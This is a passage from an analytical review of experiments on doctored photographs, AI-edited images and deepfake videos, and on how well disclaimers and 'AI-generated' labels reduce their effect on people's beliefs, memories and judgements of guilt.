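| Royal wedding, experiment 3 | 10 (29) | 20 (78) | 10 (60) |

Nash writes that in the third experiment, people who saw the genuine photograph gave higher estimates. This is evidently a slip, because both his table of results and his pooled analysis show lower estimates for that group. The median estimate in that experiment was the same for the bad forgery as for the genuine photograph, so the reliable difference came from elsewhere in the distribution of estimates.

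In the second experiment, the forgeries also affected estimates of arrests and of British public support for the wedding, though for arrests only the bad forgery differed reliably from the genuine photograph. In the third, they affected estimates of arrests but not of public support. They had no reliable effect on answers to the other seven questions in each experiment.

### The three experiments together

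Nash combined the results, grouping the labelled forgery with the two bad ones as "unbelievable" fakes. His effect size starts from *A*, the chance that a random person who saw a forgery gave a higher answer than a random person who saw the genuine photograph, counting a tie as half. The usual conversion to a standardised effect size is:

$$d_A = \sqrt{2}\; z(A)$$

Again, *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. If the forgery has no effect, *A* is 50% and the effect size is 0. The table gives some of the pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals.

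| Question | Convincing forgery against genuine photograph | Labelled or obvious forgery against genuine photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Number of protesters | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) |
| Number of arrests | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) |
| Violence of the protesters | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.50) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.38) |
| Wish to attend a similar event | −0.08 (−0.28 to 0.12) | 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) |
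| Likelihood of protesting at one | −0.01 (−0.22 to 0.21) | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) |

For the number of protesters, 0.50 means that *A* is about 64%, and 0.70 means that it is about 69%.

Nash asked ten questions in more than one experiment, and seven of them showed no reliable effect when he combined the results. Because a few differences will turn up by chance among so many questions, he also calculated much wider 99.9% intervals. The effects on protester numbers remained reliable under this stricter test. For arrests, only the effect of the unbelievable fakes did, and the effect on violence did not. The protester result is also the most trustworthy because Nash had chosen that question in advance as the critical one.

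The forgeries had the most effect on participants' beliefs about the protesters, whom they directly showed. They had no reliable effect on participants' own support for the wedding or their future intentions. Sacchi and colleagues had found more reliable effects, in 16 of 27 tests.

Nash concluded that making a forgery obvious did not reliably reduce its effect. That is literally true, but his results support his own prediction more than the conclusion suggests. In all three experiments, the forgery had a smaller effect when it was labelled or obvious. The estimated reduction for protester numbers was 0.20, with an interval from 0 to 0.40. The best estimate is that knowing about the forgery removed slightly less than a third of the effect.

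The effect that remains after a disclaimer is medium-sized by statistical convention but small in everyday terms. In the torch relay experiment, participants who saw the labelled forgery gave a median estimate of 1% protesters instead of 0.5%, so the typical participant still thought almost everyone had come to cheer.

Even that shift in belief may have been rational, depending on how much participants doubted that the protesters were fake, which Nash did not measure. A coloured outline around a pasted policeman leaves little doubt that he was added, but someone might still assume that other parts of the scene were genuine.

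### Familiarity and borrowed images

Nash considered and rejected two explanations. One is the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget that its source was unreliable. That forgetting takes time, and his participants answered moments after seeing the picture.

The other explanation is that participants guessed the aim and played along. The decoy experiment makes that unlikely for the wedding pictures. One participant in the earlier experiments commented, "Strange that people came to protest, being violent", which doesn't sound like someone who had seen through the study. But the torch relay experiment had no systematic check for suspicion, and it was the only one with a written disclaimer. A note about Photoshop is a hint about what the researcher is studying, so participants in that experiment may have guessed the aim.

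Nash proposed two other mechanisms. The first is familiarity. Seeing protesters and police, even badly pasted in, brings unrest to mind more easily, and people may mistake that ease for knowledge of the event. This is close to the fluency explanation of the truthiness effect. He cites research in which adding police officers to photographs of safe-looking places made people judge those places less safe.

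The second is borrowed mental imagery. The placards may remind people of protests they have seen elsewhere, in person or on television, and they may then mistake those images for memories of the relay or the wedding, which is a failure of source monitoring. The media had also speculated about protests before both events, so some participants may have pictured them at the time and later drawn on those images.

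His three experiments don't show which of these mechanisms is responsible, but an earlier one offers some evidence. Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, filmed 60 people as they watched a researcher perform simple actions and copied each one. Two days later, the participants watched clips that included two actions they had neither seen nor performed, such as saluting. One group saw doctored footage of themselves apparently watching the researcher perform those actions. A second group saw only the researcher, and a third saw a stranger in a different room. Everyone then rated how strongly they believed, and remembered, that they had performed each action.

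All three kinds of clip raised both ratings, even though a clip of a stranger saluting in another room is no evidence of what the viewer did. The researcher's clips had no more effect than the stranger's, so a familiar face and room added little, although they should have made the action easier to imagine. The doctored footage had a larger effect than either, by more than 1.2 standard deviations. Nash and colleagues concluded that doctored images work partly through familiarity but mostly through credibility.

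If that were also true of the protest pictures, making the forgery obvious should have removed most of the effect, but it removed less than a third. A photograph of part of a crowd may never have been strong evidence of how many people came to protest, so it had less credibility to lose. Or some participants may still have believed that the obvious forgeries were partly genuine, which a study could help test by asking them.

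### AI edits with an "AI-enhanced image" label

Graphic artists made Nash's forgeries by hand, while *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used AI. The latter is the experiment by Loftus and the MIT Media Lab that Pillay described in Time. It included a label, which Pillay's account did not mention.

The 200 American participants looked at 24 images for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the original images again. A second group saw the same set with 12 of the images edited by AI, for example to add a military vehicle or change a woman's expression. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original images, and a fourth saw AI videos made from the edited set. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then asked all the participants about the originals, with the relevant detail masked, and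 counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

| Second set of images | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the original images | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the AI-edited images | 4.64 | 5.41 |

Both groups that saw edited content had reliably more false memories than the group that saw the originals twice. The groups did not differ on the 12 images that the researchers left unedited, so the edits probably caused the increase. The group that saw edited images and the group that saw videos of edited images differed reliably in confidence, but not in the number of false memories.

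Longreads (2026) summarised the result as AI videos of edited images doubling the rate of false memories, which is correct (the ratio was 2.05). But people who saw only the original images also got more than two of the 12 questions wrong, so some of these false memories were ordinary forgetting or guessing. Beyond that baseline, the AI videos of edited images added about 2.4 wrong answers, and the edited images about 1.5.

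Participants knew in general terms that software had processed the second set of images. The researchers told them at the start that they would see images and then "filtered" versions, and labelled the second set "AI-enhanced image" in every group, including the one that saw the originals again. The researchers did not say which details had changed. "Enhanced" suggests better colours or a sharper picture more than an extra soldier, so this was much weaker disclosure than a note calling the picture a fake.

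Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that passive labels may not be enough to prevent false memories. In their experiment, false memories increased even though the edited images were labeled, but no group saw those images without the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or not at all.

The task also made some errors understandable. Most details in the two sets were the same, so someone who had forgotten whether the bride was smiling in the original could reasonably go by the second version. But the questions were about the details that differed, so participants had to remember which version a detail came from, and the label didn't help with that.

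Younger people had slightly more false memories, about 0.3 more out of 12 for every ten years' difference in age, although Pillay described them as particularly susceptible. Scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters made no reliable difference.

Ohanian's clip of his mother is most like the experiment's AI videos of original images, because Midjourney's tool animated a genuine photograph. Those videos produced slightly more false memories than the original images, but the difference was not reliable. The questions were about details such as objects and faces, not the movement the software invented, which was what touched Ohanian. Participants also hadn't made the videos themselves, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose a follow-up to test whether that matters.

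## A confession video flagged as a deepfake

Nash put a disclaimer on a forged photograph but did not ask his participants whether they believed the disclaimer. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) did ask, in three preregistered experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that it was a deepfake. All of them then rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was fake.

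Clark and Lewandowsky argue that earlier deepfake experiments could not measure how much a deepfake still influences people who have been warned about it. Most used a satirical clip that was already online and compared people who saw it with and without a warning. That comparison can show that a warning helps, but measuring the remaining influence also requires a group that never hears the fake message.

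### John Carter takes a bribe

In the first experiment, 175 American participants watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local government official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. In the deepfake, he admits taking a bribe and says where he has hidden the money. To make it, the psychologists filmed an actor playing Carter and used face-swapping software to replace his face with another actor's. The control group saw the original footage with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words.

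Before watching, the 75 people shown the deepfake read a specific warning, meaning one about the item itself. It included the words "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of deepfakes. Participants then answered the question "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" on a seven-point scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero meant "impossible to say", a sensible answer for people with no evidence about Carter.

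Warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.28). Warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office, by about the same margin. When the psychologists asked people to explain their answers, 53% of the warned group called Carter guilty and cited the video, compared with 12% of the control group. Only ten of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

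The way the psychologists excluded inattentive people may have inflated the gap. They dropped 29 people who failed an attention check asking where Carter had hidden the money. The control group could not hear that part, so the check can only have applied to people who heard the confession. It would therefore have removed people in the warned group who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake, but not equally inattentive people in the control group.

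### Specific and generic warnings

The second experiment divided 275 people into seven groups. Six saw either the deepfake or the genuine recording of the actor's confession, with no warning, a specific warning or a generic one. The generic warning was only a notice that fakes exist, worded "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The seventh group saw the control video and averaged −0.29.

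| Mean guilt rating, from −3 to +3 | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine recording. The specific warning removed a little under two-thirds of the deepfake's effect, more than double the share that Nash's disclaimers and bad editing removed. The remaining effect was 0.60 standard deviations relative to the control group, though the interval is wide (0.14 to 1.05) because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

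The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much, but it did not make people think the video was fake. On the same scale, viewers of the deepfake rated its fakeness at 0.18 with the generic warning and 0.27 with no warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Generic warnings also reduced belief in the genuine confession, which is the main objection to them. Viewers who read one rated Carter's guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 without a warning. The warning seemed to lower guilt ratings more for the fake than for the genuine video, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend that platforms avoid generic warnings altogether. They connect the result with the "generalized uncertainty" that Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) described in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* after studying a deepfake of Barack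 Obama.

A specific but false warning does similar damage. People who read that the genuine recording was a deepfake leaned towards believing it (0.97) and rated Carter's guilt at 1.29. Guilty people caught on camera can therefore benefit from claiming that the recording is fake, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and Marquart tested the effect of such accusations about an authentic video in an experiment whose second wave included 788 people. An accusation of misinformation or disinformation lowered the video's credibility for at least three days but did not change people's views on the policy it discussed.

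### Amelia Palmer eats a burger

Clark and Lewandowsky used a different story in their third experiment, which had 223 participants in Britain. In a two-minute confession video, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer told her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. This time generative AI software produced the deepfake, after training on one three-minute clip of the actor telling an unrelated story. Half the participants saw the deepfake and half saw the genuine recording, with or without the specific warning.

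Participants rated whether she "was seen eating a burger". Ratings averaged 2.00 for the genuine video without a warning and 1.04 for the deepfake with a warning. The share of participants who thought she had done it and cited the video fell from 88% to 56% when the deepfake came with a warning.

This experiment had no control group, so the psychologists compared the ratings with zero, which meant "impossible to say". But people who saw no confession might not have given a rating of zero. John Carter's control groups gave ratings slightly below zero, and viewers who are cynical about influencers might start above it. The results are good evidence that a warning failed to bring people back to "impossible to say", but weak evidence about how much of their belief came from the fake.

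### Viewers who said the video was fake

In each experiment the psychologists also looked separately at people who saw the deepfake after a warning and then said that it was one.

| Warned viewers who said the deepfake was fake | Number | Mean guilt rating | Mean of control group | Judged guilty, citing the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 52 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 54% |
| Experiment 2 | 47 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 45% |
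| Experiment 3 | 30 | 0.67 | no control group | 50% |

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that these people knew the video was fake and relied on it anyway. If so, this is a clear case of the continued influence effect, since forgetting or missing the warning can't explain it. But there are several problems with how they chose the subgroup.

First, the psychologists merged "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they coded the answers, so someone who answered "maybe yes" to whether the video was a deepfake apparently counted as knowing it was. In the second experiment, they also pooled people who had read the specific warning with people who had read the generic one. Of the 47 people counted as knowing, only 28 had read that this particular video was fake. The others had worked it out or guessed.

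Selecting people by an answer they gave after watching also undermines the random assignment, because the control group contains everyone assigned to it while the subgroup contains only people who said yes to one question. Some people tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks, and a yes counts as a high score on both "Do you think John Carter is guilty?" and "Do you think the video is a deepfake?" Selecting people who said yes to the second question would overrepresent them and raise the average score on the first.

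The results are also imprecise because they come from so few people. The interval for the subgroup in the second experiment runs from 0.03 to 0.85 standard deviations, so the true effect might be close to zero or large.

Many in the subgroup also did not rely on the warning. In the first experiment, 42% of those who thought the video was fake mentioned the warning as a reason, and 62% mentioned something about the video, such as visual defects. In the third, 20% mentioned the warning and 80% the video. Clark and Lewandowsky interpret this as distrust of the warning, which seemed to come from a social media platform. People asked for reasons may also just mention a visible flaw because it is a better reason than having read a notice.

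### How much doubt would explain the result

Under Bayes' rule, viewers who think a warning might be wrong should still give the video some weight. The second experiment has enough groups for a rough estimate of how much the warned viewers would have to doubt the warning for their answers to be reasonable.

Suppose a viewer would rate Carter at 2.14 if sure that the video was genuine and at −0.29 if sure that it was fake. If the steps on the scale are equal, a viewer who thinks there is a chance *c* that it is genuine should land that fraction of the way from the lower rating to the higher:

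$$c = \frac{\text{warned} - \text{control}}{\text{unwarned} - \text{control}} = \frac{0.62 + 0.29}{2.14 + 0.29} \approx 0.37$$

So if the people who read the specific warning thought there was a 37% chance that the video was genuine, that would explain the whole effect among them. Their average fakeness rating was 1.88, or "probably yes", and someone who gives that answer could well see a one-in-three chance that the video is genuine. For the subgroup who said that the video was fake, the same calculation gives 30%, which is possible for someone who answered "maybe yes" but implausible for someone who answered "definitely yes".

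Doubt about the warning explains the first experiment less well. That experiment had no unwarned group, but if the unwarned average of 2.14 from the second experiment is a fair stand-in, doubt could explain the ratings of the 52 people who said the video was fake only if they thought there was a 50% chance it was genuine. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as the whole warned group's, so the other 23 people must also have averaged about 0.87. If doubt were driving the answers, those 23 should have been much surer of Carter's guilt. In the later experiments, people who did not call the video fake were somewhat surer than those who did. By the same arithmetic, they averaged about 1.1 against 0.43 in the second experiment, and about 1.6 against 0.67 in the third.

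In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated its fakeness at 0.27, close to "impossible to say", yet rated Carter's guilt at 2.14. If they were weighing the video as evidence, it is strange that they were almost sure he was guilty while undecided about whether the confession had happened. They may not have considered that the video could be a deepfake until they were asked. Or they may have answered the guilt question as if it were about a story, in which it didn't matter much whether the video was real.

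### Answering within the story

John Carter is fictional, so whether he took a bribe has no answer outside the psychologists' story. The story includes a video of him confessing and a notice that the video is fake. A participant who follows this carefully should answer "impossible to say". Another might judge him as they would a film character and conclude that he took the bribe because he confesses on screen. On a seven-point scale, that answer looks the same as one from someone misled by a deepfake.

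Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction", a fictional fake about a fictional man, and concede that they cannot rule it out. They argue, however, that people readily make moral judgements about fictional characters, and that few viewers would call a film villain innocent because the film is fiction. The participants' written explanations also engaged with the evidence in the scenario, and none suggested confusion about its structure.

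The film comparison supports the objection better than it supports the defence. A film villain is guilty in the story because the film shows what happens in the story. A deepfake inside a story shows something that did not happen in it, so a participant who treats it like an ordinary film scene has lost track of the set-up, and the experiment measures that mistake. The written explanations are weak evidence too. The psychologists give "He admitted that he took the money" as an example of an answer they coded as guilty because of the video, but someone who had taken the confession as part of the plot would write the same thing.

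The psychologists propose checking in future studies whether participants understand the fictional scenario. Researchers could simply ask, "In this story, did John Carter say these words?" If participants answered no but still judged Carter guilty, that would be much better evidence that a video can influence people who know it is fake.

The objection can't easily explain why the warning removed so much of the effect. Viewers who ignored the warning would have rated Carter at about 2.14, so at most some of the warned viewers were answering within the story.

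### A deepfake witness to a hit-and-run

Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on a larger follow-up with a more detailed story. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash in which a woman named Simone Brown was badly hurt and a white sedan drove off. The briefing also quoted Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician, on the state of the roads.

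The control group read only that. The others then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who said she had seen the driver "clear as day" and that it was Whittaker. This time the person in the fake was accusing someone else. Before the video, some of them saw a full-screen warning for at least five seconds that the video was "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". The warning combined an origin label with a harm label.

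In both experiments, warned viewers thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did, but less guilty than unwarned viewers did. The published statistics imply that the warning cut guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. In the second, every group that saw the video still scored at least one standard deviation above the control group. These samples are more than four times the size of Clark and Lewandowsky's largest, so there is little doubt that a warning partly works in this kind of task.

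Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have other reasons to distrust the person on screen. In the first experiment they gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners rate foreign-accented speakers as less credible. The Indian-accented witness instead produced slightly higher guilt scores, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and viewers were less likely to think the video was fake. The researchers suggest that British listeners could hear flaws more easily in a synthetic British voice than in an unfamiliar accent.

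The second experiment used a blunter manipulation, a voiceover that introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with past fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings by about 0.68 standard deviations, more than the warning did overall. The warning had less effect when she was discredited, lowering guilt ratings by about 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 when she was introduced as a doctor. Viewers who already distrusted the fraudster had less belief for the warning to remove, which could explain much of the difference.

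The published figures imply that, among warned viewers, the discredited witness still led to guilt ratings about 0.45 standard deviations lower than the doctor did. Her criminal record should not have mattered to viewers who accepted the warning, because she could not be lying about an accusation she never made. Many warned viewers must therefore have treated the accusation as something she had really said. They may have doubted the warning, which was worded only as "likely to be false", or they may have been answering within the story again, since Whittaker is as fictional as Carter.

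The flagged video opened with a voiceover that was separate from the podcast clip, and the warning made people trust the voiceover less too. Spearing and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which general warnings did little to help people detect deepfakes and often lowered their trust in all content.

### The gap in the story

Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation, taken from research on the continued influence effect, for why some influence remains after a warning. When people read about an event, they build a mental model of what happened and who caused it. If someone then tells them that part of it is false, the model has a gap. People dislike such gaps and tend to keep using the false information until they have something to replace it.

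In the hit-and-run story, the deepfake witness names Whittaker as the driver of the white sedan. The warning discredits that claim, but somebody was driving, and nothing else in the briefing identifies the driver. People asked who did it may then fall back on Whittaker because he is the only candidate. The researchers use this account to explain the surprising finding that corrections often do remove the effect of false accusations on how people judge someone's character. In those studies the false information was usually a list of unconnected bad behaviours, so correcting it left no unexplained event.

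If this account is right, the deepfake's remaining influence should shrink if the warning also names another suspect, or if police clear Whittaker because he was abroad. The experiments did not test this. The alibi should also reduce that influence if it comes from viewers doubting the warning, so naming another driver without mentioning Whittaker would be a cleaner test. Even that would give a reasonable person some reason to think him innocent.

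This explanation doesn't fit John Carter's bribe well. Without the video there is no missing money or unexplained planning decision, so taking the confession away leaves nothing to account for. The same is true of Amelia Palmer's burger. Something else probably kept warned viewers leaning towards guilt in those experiments.

### Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of nested fiction. Hameleers and three colleagues published one in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys over about a week in 2021. Some saw a genuine political address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake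 showed Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic congresswoman, seeming to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue.

Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, most of all among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Opponents' ratings barely changed, mostly because they were already near the minimum. The deepfakes did not change views on the issues, and Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not become more supportive of the riot.

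Some participants read a point-by-point fact check right after the video. It made them even less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media literacy tips that people read before the video had almost no effect.

On average, viewers disbelieved the video and still thought less of the person in it, but this doesn't prove that the same viewers did both. A video can be much less believable than a real speech and still convince a minority, whose lower opinions could pull down the average. Petrova reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how large that minority would have to be.

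The damage may also be rational, because a small chance of something outrageous can matter more than a large chance of something mild. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a politician made a slightly rude remark, which would lower the viewer's rating of the politician by 1 point if true. The expected drop is 0.4 points. Another viewer sees a video of the same politician praising rioters, thinks there is a 15% chance that it happened, and would lower the rating by 5 points if it did. The expected drop is 0.75 points, even though the second video is much less credible.

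The same team's earlier results fit this pattern. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested 1,187 people in the same two countries. They found a deepfake with plausible content substantially more credible than deepfakes with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more harm to the Democratic politician they showed. In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), a study of 802 people, a deepfake that viewers rated low in credibility still gave them a false belief and lowered their view of the politician. A crudely edited version also caused the false belief.

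The fact check is harder to fit into the calculation. It lowered belief further, so the expected loss should have fallen too. If the reputational damage didn't change at all, some of it probably didn't come from belief. The viewer had watched a familiar person appear to say something repellent, and may have kept associating that person with the feeling it caused.

### Evidence that points the other way

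Fact checks sometimes work. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fakes that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos hurt the innocent politician's reputation, but a journalistic fact check reduced or even eliminated the harm. The fact check may have worked better here partly because it could refute a specific allegation, such as taking a bribe, whereas the Pelosi and Buma fakes gave an impression of each person's character. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

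Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments also can't show whether video has more effect than other formats. Their control group heard no confession in any form, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of a confession. A typed transcript with the same warning might have had as large an effect. Dan found that text-only fakes did not cause the harm that videos did, but other researchers have found little or no advantage for video. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, hired a professional actor to make new deepfakes and found them about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio.

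For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers in Ireland asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of politicians quickly with easily available tools, then tested them on 443 people. The fakes planted false memories, but their effect on opinions of the politicians was modest, and one of the two stories had no effect on opinions. PsyPost's summary, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, adds in its headline that they may not work better than plain text.

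Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed research up to April 2024. They screened 2,004 papers and found only 22 that tested what deepfakes do to beliefs, memories or behaviour, or what makes people susceptible. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, and their results were mixed. Two found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text, two found them no more credible, and two found that they created no more false memories than a written description did. Ching and colleagues conclude that alarm about deepfakes far exceeds the evidence.

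Most of that research concerns fakes shown without a warning, so it applies only indirectly to Clark and Lewandowsky's work. But it does weaken their policy advice. They argue that regulators should consider removing or banning deepfakes because warnings don't remove all of a deepfake's influence. If a written lie keeps as much influence after a correction, a rule aimed only at deepfakes would leave most of that problem in place.

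### A week later

None of the 22 studies in the review measured effects after a delay. Ching and colleagues worry about a sleeper effect, which could leave a warned viewer more affected a month later than at first. Clark and Lewandowsky also asked their questions within minutes, when the warning was fresh, as did Spearing and colleagues.

The three surveys by Hameleers and colleagues are some evidence against that worry. The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week, whereas a sleeper effect would have made it grow. But participants saw the clips in a survey, not in an election campaign where opponents could keep posting them. In the American sample, a second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi without making the clip more believable, so the recovery may depend on people not seeing it again.

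## AI labels on images in social media posts

Viewers of John Carter's confession read a warning about that video before it started. People on social media usually get less, often a few words in a small banner they can scroll past. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested such banners on 7,579 Americans in two preregistered survey experiments, one in October 2023 with 3,223 participants and one that December with 4,356.

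Each participant saw one post, from a set of 14 in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Every post paired a short caption with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. One claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they arrested him in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some participants saw the post with a label under the image, and others saw no label.

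Participants first said how likely they were to share, like, comment on or look into the post. They then answered unrelated questions meant to distract them from the post and its label. Finally, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim on a five-point scale.

### Origin labels and harm labels

In the first experiment, the researchers took label wording from real platforms and policies. In the second, they built the labels from parts to compare an origin label (how the image was made), a harm label (that it could mislead) and a label with both. The table shows how much each label changed belief in the post's claim. The approximate figures are calculated from the published averages and interaction terms.

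| Experiment | What the label told viewers | Change in belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI-Generated": made with artificial intelligence | −0.14 |
| 1 | "Artificial": edited or digitally altered | about −0.20 |
| 1 | "Manipulated": altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| 1 | "False": reviewed by independent fact-checkers | −0.23 |
| 2 | Made with artificial intelligence | about −0.23 |
| 2 | Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
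| 2 | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| 2 | Made with artificial intelligence, and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| 2 | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |

Averaged over all the labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

The first experiment suggests that harm labels work better, since "Manipulated" reduced belief reliably more than "AI-Generated" did. The gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The second experiment gives that idea little support, because a plain statement that AI had made the image lowered belief about as much as a plain statement that the image could mislead. Using both statements lowered belief most, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps either statement alone makes some people suspicious, and the other adds little for them.

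The two kinds of label differed more in their effect on what people said they would do. Labels as a whole reduced the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The "AI-Generated" label reduced it by only 0.04 and 0.07, neither distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce it. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, and learning that software made it doesn't remove either reason. The experiments measured survey answers, not actual sharing.

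In the second experiment, participants also rated the image itself, and labels lowered its credibility by 0.34 standard deviations. This was the largest average effect but the least informative, because the credibility score combined ratings of how believable, accurate, authentic and manipulated the image was, and a label reading "generated using artificial intelligence" almost tells participants how to rate the last two. Anyone who read and accepted the label should have rated the image as thoroughly inauthentic, so an average fall of this size suggests that many people missed the label, doubted it or already thought the image was fake. Some participants commented that they had not noticed the label at first.

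### How much of the image's influence remains

These experiments can't show what share of an image's influence survives a label. The share would be:

$$\text{share left} = 1 - \frac{\text{fall in belief caused by the label}}{\text{rise in belief caused by the image}}$$

Wittenberg and colleagues measured how much labels reduced belief but not how much the images had raised it, because every participant saw an image. Their results therefore can't establish what share of the images' influence the labels removed. The labels in the second experiment lowered belief by 0.25 standard deviations, which would be all of that influence if the images had raised belief by 0.25 standard deviations, but only a quarter of it if they had raised belief by 1. Clark and Lewandowsky could calculate this share for their deepfake because one of their groups never heard the confession.

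To separate the effect of the image from that of the caption, the researchers would need a group that saw only the caption, as well as a group that saw nothing. The caption also states the claim, so someone who still believes that Biden became a Buddhist may be relying on the words.

### True claims with AI pictures, false claims with real ones

Every post in those experiments was false and had an AI image, so a label that made people doubt any post it was attached to would have seemed to work. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran a survey that could detect this problem. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated posts to each of 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each group were true.

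For example, an AI image could appear with the true claim that Lady Gaga would be in the second season of *Wednesday*, or with the false claim that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. A real photograph could appear with the false claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. Participants answered yes or no to a question about each claim.

One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, one in three labels was wrong, so some AI images had no label and some genuine photographs had one. The researchers compared the first group with the other two combined. They published percentages only for false claims with AI images, which people correctly rejected 82.1% of the time without labels and 84.9% with them. The other figures in the table are rough estimates from the coefficients of their statistical model.

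| Post | Change in the share who believed it when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 3 points lower |
| True claim, AI image | about 5 points lower |
| False claim, human-made image | about 3 points higher |
| True claim, human-made image | about 1 point higher (not reliable) |

Labels had the effect lawmakers hope for in the first row and caused harm in the next two. If a feed had as many false claims beside genuine photographs as beside AI images, the gain and the loss on false claims would roughly cancel out, and people would also reject more true claims. Participants were not good at telling true claims from false ones without labels (average d′ of 0.47), and they were slightly worse with them (0.41).

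Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered three ways labels might work: people might think harder about every post, think harder only about labelled posts, or simply treat a label as a sign that the claim is false. Their results best fit the third. People also kept relying on the labels in the group where a third of the labels were wrong.

Some of this reliance may be reasonable. Learning that a picture is synthetic should reduce belief to whatever the caption alone would justify, even if the claim happens to be true. No group in the survey read the captions without pictures, so it is unclear whether people discounted the true claims too heavily. Learning that a photograph probably came from a camera is likewise a reason to trust it more, though that trust is misplaced when a real photograph has a false caption.

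The survey may also have encouraged people to treat labels as clues. The researchers asked participants to identify posts containing false claims, and told those in the labelled groups that the platform used a system to label images that might be AI-generated. People casually scrolling through social media are not given this task. The researchers also could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts to make them true.

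The survey's title comes from one of the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held beforehand. The 18 participants mostly liked the idea of labels, but one group worried that if a platform wrongly put an AI label on a historic photograph, people might start to question events such as 9/11 or the Holocaust.

### The implied authenticity effect

Labelling some content may make people trust unlabelled content more, which Wittenberg and colleagues call the implied authenticity effect. They adapted the idea from the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 with news headlines. Fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked headlines more, and this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

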